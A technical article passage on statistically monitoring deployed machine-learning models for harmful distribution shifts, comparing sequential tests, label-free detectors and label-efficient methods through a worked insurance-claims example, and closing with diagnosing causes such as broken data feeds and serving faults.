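The Python library MAPIE now includes the method. Its tutorial *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring* applies the method to a simulated stream of 800 cases, with a U of 8.0% and an alarm line at 13.0%. The monitor raises no alarm on stable data, detects an abrupt shift shortly after it occurs, and takes longer to detect a slow drift.

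*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to models that adjust themselves to each new batch of data. The monitor averages the losses on the predictions, whichever version of the model made them, and compares that average with the original model's risk. The guarantee still holds because it requires bounded losses and independent observations, but not a fixed model or a particular type of shift.

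### Run length and delay

A guarantee about false alarms doesn't limit how long a rule takes to detect a real change. Statisticians therefore describe an alarm rule by two averages. The average run length is the mean time to an alarm when nothing has changed, so a longer one means fewer false alarms. The average detection delay is the mean time from a change to the alarm, counting only cases with no alarm before the change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) defines both formally.

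The insurer's two-standard-error rule gives a false alarm every 44 weeks on average and takes an average of 1.7 weeks to detect a rise to 13%. A three-standard-error rule gives a false alarm only about every 14 years, but takes four weeks to detect the same rise. Both rules use only the current week's result, so four slightly bad weeks in a row count for no more than one.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a classical rule that combines evidence from successive weeks. Each week the team could add the observed error rate minus 11.5%, the midpoint between 10% and 13%, to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. Setting the alarm at a total of 3.0 points gives about the same run length between false alarms as the three-standard-error rule, but detects a rise to 13% in under three weeks instead of four, and a rise to 12% in about six weeks instead of twelve.

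*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) compares CUSUM with three other rules on simulated data, with thresholds set to give each rule an average run length of 1,000 observations. All four took longest to detect a change that came at the beginning. CUSUM had the shortest delay in that worst case, but the other rules were faster when the change came later. The best choice therefore depends partly on whether the operator wants to limit the worst delay or expects the model to work well for a long time before anything changes.

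No rule can have both an unlimited run length and an immediate alarm, but the exchange rate is favourable. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that for long run lengths the shortest achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the run length:

delay ≈ log(average run length) / K

K is the average evidence from each observation after the change. It is about 0.0046 per claim for a rise from 10% to 13%, so multiplying the run length by ten adds only about 500 claims to the delay, or one week of hand checks. For a rise to 12%, it adds a little over two weeks. A team that gets too many false alarms can therefore make its rule much stricter without waiting much longer for a real alarm, if the rule uses the evidence efficiently.

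Podkopaev and Ramdas limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stricter requirement. A rule that has a 95% chance of never raising an alarm when there is no change has an infinite average run length. In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show that under such a limit, their own detector's delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so the worst-case delay usually has no upper limit. Saha and Ramdas find the same kind of extra delay in their detectors.

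### How good weeks can hide bad ones

When the data keep changing, there is no single new risk to estimate, so Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, which is the average risk over all cases since monitoring began. If the model has performed well for a long time, a sudden drop in performance may barely raise this average.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of claims for 20 weeks and on 16% after that. After n bad weeks, the running risk in percent is

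10 + 6n / (20 + n)

The average takes 10 weeks to reach 12%, the limit of the tolerance. By then the classifier has made 60,000 more wrong decisions than it would have made at its old error rate. The delay is proportional to the length of the good record, so after a good year it would be 26 weeks. The actual test would take longer because its alarm line is at 12.8%. After the 20 good weeks, the average takes more than 17 weeks to reach that line, and L, which is always somewhat below the observed average, takes several more.

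The test is working as designed, since the average over the whole period is within the tolerance until then. But someone deciding whether to update the model needs to know how it performs now. Newer work on scarce labels, such as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), still tests the running average.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose one remedy in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. They test whether the risk has exceeded a fixed ceiling at any moment, rather than on average. A single hypothetical gambler bets that the risk is above the ceiling, and the test raises an alarm when the gambler's capital reaches 1/δ. If the risk never exceeds the ceiling, the probability of an alarm is at most δ.

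This alone doesn't solve the problem, because the gambler loses money during the good weeks and has to win it back. With a ceiling of 12% and a constant stake of 0.3, recovering the losses from the insurer's 20 good weeks would take about 29 bad weeks. Timans and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the delay in detecting a change grows with the time before it. They reduce the losses by basing the stake on recent results and betting nothing while the average error is below the ceiling. But if "recent" covers everything since the start, the good weeks keep that average low and the gambler starts betting too late.

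A window of recent observations makes the monitor respond faster. Timans and colleagues tested several window lengths on a system that has to recognise unfamiliar images, and increased the share of such images in steps. They compared their test with a bare running average that raises an alarm as soon as it passes the ceiling. Unlike Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, this average has no margin for chance. Timans and colleagues ran both methods with 101 settings of the system and allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%.

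| Window (observations) | Bare average: mean delay | Bare average: settings above the permitted rate | Betting test: mean delay | Betting test: settings above the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 408 | 4% | 563 | 0% |
| 200 | 180 | 4% | 355 | 0% |
| 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
| 10 | 37 | 73% | 394 | 0% |

Shorter windows made the bare average much faster but caused far too many false alarms. The betting test improved substantially with a window of 200 and hardly at all after that. On records of gradual wear in a ship's turbine, the same window cut the betting test's mean delay from 1,416 observations to 419, again without false alarms. A window helps, but the operator has to choose its length without knowing how quickly the next shift will develop.

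Restarting the test avoids that choice. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed starting a new test with every observation and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention this as a way to turn their test into a change detector. Shekhar and Ramdas generalise it to confidence sequences, starting a new one at each step and raising the alarm when no value is compatible with all of them. If the operator specifies the acceptable range in advance, for example an error rate of at most 12%, the limit on the average delay does not depend on how long the model has worked well.

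The insurer's team could start a new test every Monday. The test that starts in week 21 would include no data from the earlier good weeks, so it would detect the jump to 16% in about three weeks, even with the alarm line at 12.8%.

With restarts, the test guarantees an average of at least 1/δ weeks between false alarms, rather than limiting the chance of ever raising one. Keeping δ at 5% would guarantee an average of only 20 weeks, so the team would need to set δ to 1/520 for an average of ten years. The three-week estimate already includes this stricter setting.

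Lorden's method raises an alarm only when a single test has enough evidence on its own. *E-detectors* (2022) combines the evidence from tests that started at different times, which shortens the delay before an alarm. For a model that has been in use for months, restarted tests seem the best basis for an alarm. The running average is still useful for judging the model's whole record, for example in an annual review.

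### Setting the tolerance

All of these tests need a tolerance or a ceiling, which statistics can't determine. Dolin and colleagues would base it on the smallest loss that matters clinically. The insurer could ask how many extra wrong decisions a week would make it act. Its present tolerance allows up to 2,000. But a tolerance of zero would be too strict, because the test would react to negligible rises, as ADWIN does.

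The team should choose the tolerance before it looks at recent results. Otherwise it could pick one just above or below the loss it has already seen, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The insurer should also distinguish the loss it will tolerate from the loss the test is likely to detect. With a two-point tolerance and an old error rate estimated from 5,000 claims, a rise to 13% could go unnoticed for eight years. Labelling 15,000 more of the old claims would lower the alarm line to 12.4% and cut the wait to about 45 weeks. Setting the test's tolerance to one point instead would cut the wait to about 11 weeks without any extra labelling. A rise to 12%, which the insurer would accept, would still take years to set off the alarm. However, the 5% limit on false alarms would then cover only rises of up to one point.

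For the same reason, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is as good as before. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which tests whether making language models more efficient also makes them less accurate, points out that nothing special happens at a test's threshold, so a model that barely passes may still be slightly worse.

Setting a separate tolerance for each region leaves far fewer checks for each test. If the insurer tests all 20 regions, divides the 5% among them and checks 25 claims a week in each, it would take two or three weeks to detect a rise in one region's error rate to 30%, but about 38 weeks to detect a rise to 16%. To find moderate losses sooner, it could check more claims from the regions where errors would do the most damage, and weight the results so that its estimate of the overall error rate remains correct.

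## Judging harm when true labels are missing, few or late

The tests in the previous section need true labels for a random sample of recent cases. The insurer gets 500 of these labels a week, but a lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default. So researchers have looked for ways to use a model's inputs and outputs to judge harm, with few or no new labels.

No label-free method can reliably detect a change in the correct labels if the inputs stay the same. If the insurer stops covering slow leaks and the incoming claims don't change, a monitor without labels gets the same kind of data before and after. It is equally likely to raise an alarm in either period, so its chance of detecting the harm is no better than its false-alarm rate, however many claims it processes.

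Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested this limit on their own label-free detector, CALD. They swapped the class labels in ten datasets and left the inputs alone, which cut the model's accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a shifted batch of cases gets a more suspicious score than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On nine of the ten datasets the detector missed the swap, with AUROC staying within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On the tenth it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because their sampling had also slightly changed the inputs. When they changed the class proportions instead, accuracy barely moved, yet AUROC reached at least 0.92 on seven datasets.

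### What the inputs can reveal

Inputs are more informative under covariate shift. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on a case with features x. Such a shift leaves e(x) the same, so the new risk is its average over the new inputs:

R_new = E_new[e(X)]

In the earlier example, the classifier was wrong on 8% of claims up to $2,000 and 12% of larger ones, for an overall error rate of 10%. If larger claims grow from half to three quarters of the total, the insurer can calculate without new labels that the overall rate rises to 11%.

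The equation also shows why the size of a shift is a poor measure of harm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the change in the error rate depends only on how the shift reweights the cases that the model gets wrong. A shift that changes only the mix of cases the model gets right leaves the error rate the same, however visible the shift is.

Nobody knows e(x) exactly, least of all for cases unlike the old ones, so a label-free method has to estimate it or find a substitute.

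### Estimating the model's errors

The direct approach is to train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) do this in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* and feed the estimates into a sequential test. At the insurer, a monitor of this kind would work as follows:

1. Take labelled claims that the classifier did not train on, and record which ones it got wrong.
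2. Train an error estimator on them. Its output is the probability that the classifier is wrong on a claim with given details.
3. Apply the estimator to every new claim, and treat its estimates as a substitute for observed errors.
4. Put these estimates through a sequential test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's, in place of hand-checked results.

This approach is attractive because it uses so much data. If the estimates are 8% for half of a week's 100,000 claims and 12% for the other half, their average has a standard error of less than 0.01 percentage points, compared with 1.34 percentage points for 500 hand checks.

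That precision is of little use if the estimates are wrong. Suppose a new kind of damage makes up 20% of claims, and the classifier is wrong on 30% of these and 10% of the rest, so its true error rate is 14%. If the estimator was trained on almost no such claims and predicts a 12% error rate for them, its overall estimate is 10.4%. The monitor will not raise an alarm, and more claims will narrow the uncertainty around the estimate without correcting it.

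The method therefore assumes that the error estimates remain accurate on the new data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* similarly objects that fully label-free tests limit false alarms only under calibration assumptions that are difficult to validate. Once late labels arrive, an operator can at least compare the estimates with the actual errors. Good agreement is encouraging, but the estimates may be less accurate if the next shift is of a different kind.

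### Disagreement between models

Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2023, trains additional models to agree with the deployed model on the old data and disagree with it on a batch of new cases. If the new cases resemble the old ones, a model can't do both, because changing its answer on a new case also changes its answers on similar old cases. The additional models can disagree freely if the new cases are unlike anything in the old data, so widespread disagreement means that the old data no longer determine the right answers for the new cases.

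Detectron needs the original training data after deployment and has to train models again for each batch it tests. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the network learns a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single output for each case. The average of that distribution gives the deployed model's prediction, and random draws from it give alternative predictions.
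2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of m old cases that the network did not train on, and draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. Find the set that differs most from the deployed model's predictions, and record the share of cases on which it differs. Repeat this for 1,000 batches to learn how large that share gets without a shift.
3. **Deploy.** Compute the same maximum for a batch of m new cases. Raise an alarm if it reaches a level that only 10% of the old batches reached.

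In symbols, the recorded quantity is

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

where ȳᵢ is the deployed model's prediction for case i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction in draw k. D3M draws these predictions from the network's own probabilities, so φ depends heavily on how confident the network is. A network that is confidently wrong about the new cases would produce little disagreement and probably no alarm.

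D3M assumes that inputs still relate to answers in the same way, and that extra disagreement means extra error. The paper's theory supports only part of the second assumption. When a covariate shift makes the deployed model worse, at least one model that did just as well on the old data must disagree with it more on the new data than on the old. The correct rule is such a model, if it is among the models considered.

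The converse doesn't follow, because the deployed model may be right and the other one wrong. The paper includes a lemma for this direction, but it requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance, which is the largest change the shift makes to the probability of any set of cases. The cases where the two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can't rise by more than that distance, and no real shift can meet the condition.

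For the same reason, D3M's guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover every harmless shift. It covers only shifts under which no equally good model disagrees with the deployed one more than before, and a shift can break that condition without raising the error rate. If the largest disagreement among equally good models is no greater on the new data than on the old, D3M may detect a harmful shift about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however large the batch.

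Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with Detectron on three shifts known to make models worse. In the heart-disease data, the model was trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The shifted photographs came from a new collection made to resemble the training set, and the shifted tissue slides came from a different hospital. The table shows the share of batches in which each method raised an alarm.

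| Data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Heart disease | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Photographs | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

On the heart-disease data, D3M's results with 50 patients varied widely between training runs, averaging 69% with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. The same training procedure would therefore give some operators a good monitor and others a poor one. With 200 patients, the average was 99% and the standard deviation one point. The margins of error given for Detectron appear to come from 100 trials of a single trained model, so they don't show whether its results vary as much between training runs.

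D3M's rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose its settings partly by how often they detected the shift, and counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on old data. An operator can check the false-alarm rate in advance but can't tune a monitor to a shift that hasn't happened yet.

A method can also detect most harmful shifts without recognising that they are harmful. With 50 heart patients, a classifier trained only to tell old cases from new ones raised an alarm 98% of the time, more often than either disagreement method. A harmless shift is a better test, and the paper includes one drawn from the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals.

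The model in that test predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. It was trained on admissions before mid-2017 and then applied to patients from each half-year between 2018 and 2021, and its performance hardly changed. With batches of 200 patients and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, D3M raised few alarms, and fewer than the competing methods.

The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with growing numbers of patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8% rather than 0.8%. Performance fell clearly, and D3M flagged the shift, but so did all the other methods. The more informative result is that D3M did not flag the shift over the years. That is good evidence that it can avoid flagging a harmless shift, though it comes from only one set of hospital records.

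### Correcting machine-made labels with true ones

A few true labels can remove the need to trust a model's view of its own errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* introduces a method, PPRM, that combines a small hand-checked sample with many machine-made labels. The labelling model can be a large language model, another classifier, or even the deployed model itself. At each step, PPRM estimates the risk as

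R̂ = η (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x̃ⱼ), ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − η ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ)]

The first sum runs over N cases that have only a machine-made label ỹ. The second runs over n hand-checked cases that also have a true label y. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine-made labels, and setting η = 0 gives the ordinary average over the hand-checked cases.

Suppose a language model labels all of the insurer's claims for a week. The classifier disagrees with it on 14% of the 99,500 unchecked claims and 13% of the 500 checked ones. Staff found that the classifier was wrong on 11% of the checked claims. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 14% + (11% − 13%) = 12%. The formula subtracts two points because the language model's labels overstate the error rate by that much on the checked claims.

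The correction works on average for any labelling model, even a bad one, because the model's mistakes affect both groups of claims equally. This requires the checked claims to be a random sample of the same week's claims, not just the ones whose labels happen to arrive early. If customers appeal 2,000 decisions and win 1,200 of the appeals, the classifier was wrong on 60% of the appealed claims, but that figure is almost no guide to the error rate on the other 98,000.

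A better labelling model makes the estimate less noisy. If ρ is the correlation between the classifier's true errors and its disagreements with the labelling model, and N is much larger than n, the best choice of η makes the estimate from n hand checks about as precise as one from n / (1 − ρ²) hand checks alone. The next table applies this to the insurer, assuming that there are only two possible decisions and that the labelling model's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

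| Share of claims the labelling model gets right | Hand checks that would give the same precision as 500 with PPRM |
|---|---|
| 80% | 600 |
| 90% | 820 |
| 95% | 1,260 |

If the labelling model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, the benefit shrinks or disappears. If the labelling model is right on 95% of claims and the classifier on only 90%, the insurer should ask why the labelling model isn't making the decisions. The reason may be cost, since PPRM can use the expensive model on a sample and leave most claims to the cheaper classifier.

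PPRM applies the same kind of sequential test to these estimates. The limit δ on false alarms still holds, whatever the quality of the labelling model, as long as η depends only on earlier data. However, a single estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, so the confidence bound has to allow for a wider range of values, which offsets some of the gain.

The experiments used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and usually allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much looser than the insurer's 5%. In the image test, noise in the pictures gradually increased, and the running risk crossed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised the alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only true labels raised it at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor did not raise it during the experiment. When the deployed model itself supplied the machine-made labels, under a different loss,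 PPRM raised the alarm at about step 760 and the test that used only true labels at about step 790.

In the other main test, a small language model answered multiple-choice and similar questions that became harder from step 200. Its running risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with PPRM and 530 with true labels alone. The alarm came earlier with a stronger labelling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with 509 with the weakest model. Fixing η at 1 delayed the weakest model's alarm to step 528, only slightly earlier than with true labels alone.

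These savings are modest. In the image test, PPRM cut the delay after the crossing from 200 steps to 160. Each step supplied one true label, so this saved 40 labels, which the insurer's staff produce in less than half a working day. Saving one fifth would matter more for a moderate loss that takes months to detect, because it would shorten a 12-week wait by more than two weeks.

### A detector for tabular foundation models

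CALD, the detector that missed the swapped labels, monitors tabular foundation models, which are networks trained on millions of artificial tables. TabPFN (PFN stands for prior-fitted network) and TabICL are two such networks. The user supplies labelled examples along with the new cases, and the network predicts their labels without further training. Like other models, these networks fail when the new cases no longer resemble the labelled examples.

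CALD adapts the idea of forced disagreement to these networks:

1. Set aside a small group of old cases with true labels, called the anchor.
2. Take a batch of other old cases and record the network's predictions for them. Briefly retrain the last layers of a copy of the network to be right on the anchor and to contradict those predictions.
3. Record the copy's loss on the anchor. Start again from the original network with another batch, 50 times in all.
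4. Do the same with a batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if the anchor loss is lower than in all but about 5% of the old batches.

A low loss is the warning sign because contradicting the network on unfamiliar cases damages its answers on the anchor much less than contradicting it on familiar ones. The method limits false alarms to about 7% per batch when the inputs have not changed, but it has no such limit for harmless shifts. The theorem that predicts a lower loss after a shift applies only to extreme shifts, and Nguyen and colleagues found that none of the ten datasets they checked met its condition.

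On its own, this signal often mistakes change for harm. The researchers therefore propose a second signal, the drop in the network's confidence:

μ = average confidence in the true label on old cases − average highest confidence on new cases

The detector then raises an alarm only if the anchor loss is unusually low and μ exceeds a threshold. It uses μ because a well-calibrated network that is 84% confident on average should be right 84% of the time, so a fall in confidence indicates a fall in accuracy. But even with perfect calibration, μ is not quite the loss of accuracy. If a network with two classes is 90% confident on every old case, its average confidence in the true label is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Without any shift, μ is then −8 points, and the threshold has to allow for that.

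The researchers tested the combination with TabPFN on seven shifts they classed as harmless and eight they classed as harmful. The table gives the average share of batches in which each version made the right decision. It also gives each version's result on Bank Marketing, a dataset about a bank's telephone sales campaigns, whose shift they classed as harmless.

| Version | Silent on harmless shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silent on Bank Marketing |
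|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor loss only | 50% | 80% | 23% |
| Confidence only | 76% | 97% | 0% |
| Both required | 83% | 77% | 23% |

Requiring both signals removed many false alarms and reduced detection only slightly. On a dataset about hospital readmission of diabetes patients, the share of batches without an alarm rose from 0% to 100%. On Bank Marketing, the share did not rise, because the network's confidence collapsed even though its accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, and both signals therefore indicated harm. The opposite failure would be more dangerous, because an overconfident network's confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls, and requiring both signals would then suppress a correct alarm.

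In this comparison, the plain confidence signal detected 20 percentage points more of the harmful shifts than the combination did, and raised alarms on only seven points more of the harmless ones. The anchor loss adds the formal limit on false alarms when nothing has changed, but an operator who cares more about missed failures might prefer the confidence signal alone.

Whether Bank Marketing counts as a failure also depends on the tolerance. The study treats a loss of up to 4.8 points as harmless. Under the insurer's two-point tolerance, the Bank Marketing alarms would be correct, and so would alarms on three other datasets in the harmless group, where accuracy fell by 2.8 to 4.5 points. Yet on one of them, CelebA's celebrity photographs, the combined detector raised no alarm in 97% of batches. An operator can't simply set such a detector to a two-point tolerance, because the same fall in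 confidence corresponds to different losses of accuracy on different data.

### How the four approaches compare

| Approach | New true labels | Main assumption | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error estimator with sequential test | None | Error estimates stay accurate on new data | Limited false alarms, if the assumption holds | Misses errors on kinds of cases that were rare in training |
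| Disagreement (D3M) | None | Inputs and answers stay related as before, and more disagreement means more error | Limited false alarms, if possible disagreement has not risen | Unreliable with small batches |
| Corrected machine labels (PPRM) | A steady random sample | The sample represents current cases | False-alarm probability of at most δ, whatever the labelling model's quality | Gains little from a poor labelling model |
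| Two signals (CALD with confidence) | None, but needs labelled old cases | Confidence falls when accuracy does | Limited false alarms, if inputs have not changed | Misled by confidence that falls too far or not at all |

Of the four, only PPRM can detect a new rule about slow leaks when the claims themselves haven't changed, because only PPRM receives current labels. Its guarantee is also the only one that applies to the actual risk without relying on another model's accuracy. It seems the best choice for an operator who can get even a few labels a day, and the others are mainly for operators who can't.

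### Buying labels before acting

Suppose the insurer had a label-free monitor with D3M's detection rate on 50 photographs, 74%, and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If a harmful shift is under way in one week out of 20, only 28% of the alarms will be real:

(0.05 × 0.74) / (0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.28

The insurer could then draw a fresh random sample of claims and check them by hand. If it fixes the sample size beforehand and tests only once, it doesn't need a confidence sequence. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the error rate has risen by exactly the tolerated two points, and an 80% chance of confirming a larger rise. With the old error rate estimated from 5,000 claims, it needs about 480 checks if the true rate is now 16%, and about 2,400 if it is 14%. At 13%, no number of new checks is enough, because the uncertainty about the old rate is too large.

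About one week of ordinary hand checks is usually enough to tell whether a rise to 16% has occurred. A positive result from the sample after a label-free alarm raises the probability that the harm is real from 28% to about 86%. The sample will miss one in five real rises, so the team should keep monitoring after a negative result. The team may also find that the alarm came from a broken data feed rather than a change in the claims, in which case a different repair is needed.

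Paying staff to label data is better than using a more sophisticated monitor when they can produce the labels within days and the loss that matters is large. It also requires no assumption about the type of shift. It can be simpler even than PPRM. A labelling model that is right on 80% of claims is worth only about 100 extra hand checks a week, which may cost less than building and maintaining the PPRM system. A model that is right on 95% is worth about 760, which probably justifies the cost of machine-made labels.

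PPRM becomes the better choice when each label takes a panel of specialists, or when the loss is so moderate that confirming it would take thousands of checks, because it makes better use of a limited number of labels. A lender may not have the true label yet, since no one can know today whether a borrower will default next year. In the meantime, the lender has to rely on label-free estimates, and can use the labels from older loans to measure how wrong those estimates have been in the past.

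The insurer should keep checking some claims at random even when no monitor raises an alarm, because a change in the rules that leaves the claims looking the same might never set off a label-free monitor.

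## Finding the cause and choosing the repair

Suppose hand checks confirm that the insurer's error rate has risen from 10% to 13%. Retraining may still be the wrong response, because the rise could have several causes, some of them outside the model.

| Cause | What has changed | Typical evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | How the pipeline records claims | Sudden jump in zeros, missing values or unknown codes | Fix the feed |
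| Changed base rate | Share of claims that need review | Probabilities too low or too high across the board | Recalibrate |
| Changed relation between inputs and outcomes | Right decision for the same details | New errors concentrated on one kind of claim | Retrain on data that reflect the change |
| Harder cases | How much the recorded details reveal | A model trained on recent claims does little better | No update restores the old error rate |

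### Four causes of the same rise

A broken data feed can look exactly like a change in customer behaviour. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. When subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them will cancel. Recorded activity also falls if a failed join replaces their activity counts with zeros, but that doesn't make anyone more likely to cancel. Hospitals have a similar problem when coding standards change. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) recommends remapping the model's inputs in such cases, and points out that a technical fault can make an accurate model appear to have got worse.

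A changed base rate, or label shift, needs only a small correction. If the share of claims that need review rises from π_old to π_new, then

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

A rise from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds by 1.71. This turns a predicted probability of 50% into 63%, as in the missing-receipt example, and one of 37% into 50%. If the insurer reviews every claim above 50%, it will now also review claims the model used to put between 37% and 50%. The correction adds 0.54 to the log-odds of every prediction, so the team has to estimate only one number.

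Adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't help if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Suppose slow leaks make up 3% of claims, and the classifier correctly approved all of them until the insurer stopped covering them. The new rule then accounts for the whole three-point rise, but raising every prediction would send many other claims to examiners too. The classifier needs retraining, but if the rule changed four weeks ago, most labels in a year of training data would follow the old rule, and four weeks of hand checks include only about 60 slow-leak claims. Because the insurer knows the new rule, it can relabel the old slow-leak claims, or bypass the classifier and send all such claims to examiners. It could do neither if the change were a new type of fraud that nobody yet understood.

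Finally, the claims may have become harder to judge, like the winter claims in the earlier example. Suppose a fifth of all claims now come with blurred photographs instead of clear ones, and even the best possible model is right on only 80% of them, down from 95% when the photographs were clear. The overall error rate rises by three percentage points, and training on blurred photographs won't undo the increase. The insurer could ask customers for clearer photographs or have people judge the doubtful claims.

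To see how much an update could recover, the team can train a trial model on some of the recent labelled claims and test it on the rest. A poor result doesn't prove that the claims are harder, because the trial model may have had too few labels.

A model's measured performance can also fall because people start using it on different cases. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. The number rose to 136 in February 2021, when the hospital began using the model on a much broader group of patients, but it was only 22 among the original group. The hospital therefore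 had to decide whether screening the broader group was worth the effort, which is a separate question from whether the model had decayed.

### Faults outside the model

A hosted language model can give worse answers even if neither the model nor its users' requests have changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traces a month of complaints about its Claude models to three faults in the systems that ran them. In the table below, a token is a word or part of a word.

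| Fault | Introduced | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Corrected routing, from September 4 |
| Misconfigured servers | August 25 | Stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25–26 | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rollbacks on September 4 and 12, then an exact calculation in place of an approximate one |

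The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A small fault is also hard to see in an average. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a failure rate of 0.8% would have been smaller than the standard error of the insurer's weekly error rate. Comparing results by server type would have been more sensitive.

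The company's regular evaluations missed the problem too, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

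Retraining would not have fixed any of these problems, because the new model would have run on the same servers with the same faults. The postmortem is Anthropic's own account and doesn't measure how much worse the answers became, but it gives a specific fault and repair for each problem. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

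Similar complaints in 2026 had different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model, mainly in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. It reversed the first and last changes and fixed the bug. The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the damage it did only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

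### Estimating what a repair would recover

Leest and colleagues developed a similar test for models whose current labels are missing or late. It uses old cases with known answers to reproduce what has happened to the new ones. Suppose the insurer's logs show that the join with customers' claim histories now fails for 40% of claims, while water damage has grown from 10% to 20% of claims. The team would proceed as follows:

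1. Take a set of old claims with known right decisions.
2. Reproduce the fault by deleting the claim history from a random 40% of them and filling the gaps with zeros, as the pipeline does.
3. Reproduce the change in the mix of claims by counting each water-damage claim twice and every other claim 0.89 times. The weights must come from features that the fault has not affected.
4. Run the classifier on the altered claims. Its weighted error rate is an estimate of the current one.
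5. Repeat the test without the fault but with the same weights. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing the join.

If the estimated error rate is 12.5% with the fault and 10.5% without it, fixing the join should prevent about 2,000 wrong decisions a week. When there are several faults, the team removes one at a time and leaves the others in place, because the gain from one repair can depend on the other faults.

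The researchers showed why the source of a shift matters by estimating a model's F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged subscribers who cancel with the share of cancellations the model catches. Estimating it by reweighting old cases gave an average error of only 0.01 when subscribers' behaviour had changed. When a join had failed, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed.

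Reproducing both kinds of change usually gave better estimates. On twelve public datasets with artificially missing values, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for ordinary reweighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. But for loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave a smaller error in the F1 score, 2.9 points compared with 3.4 for reproducing both changes.

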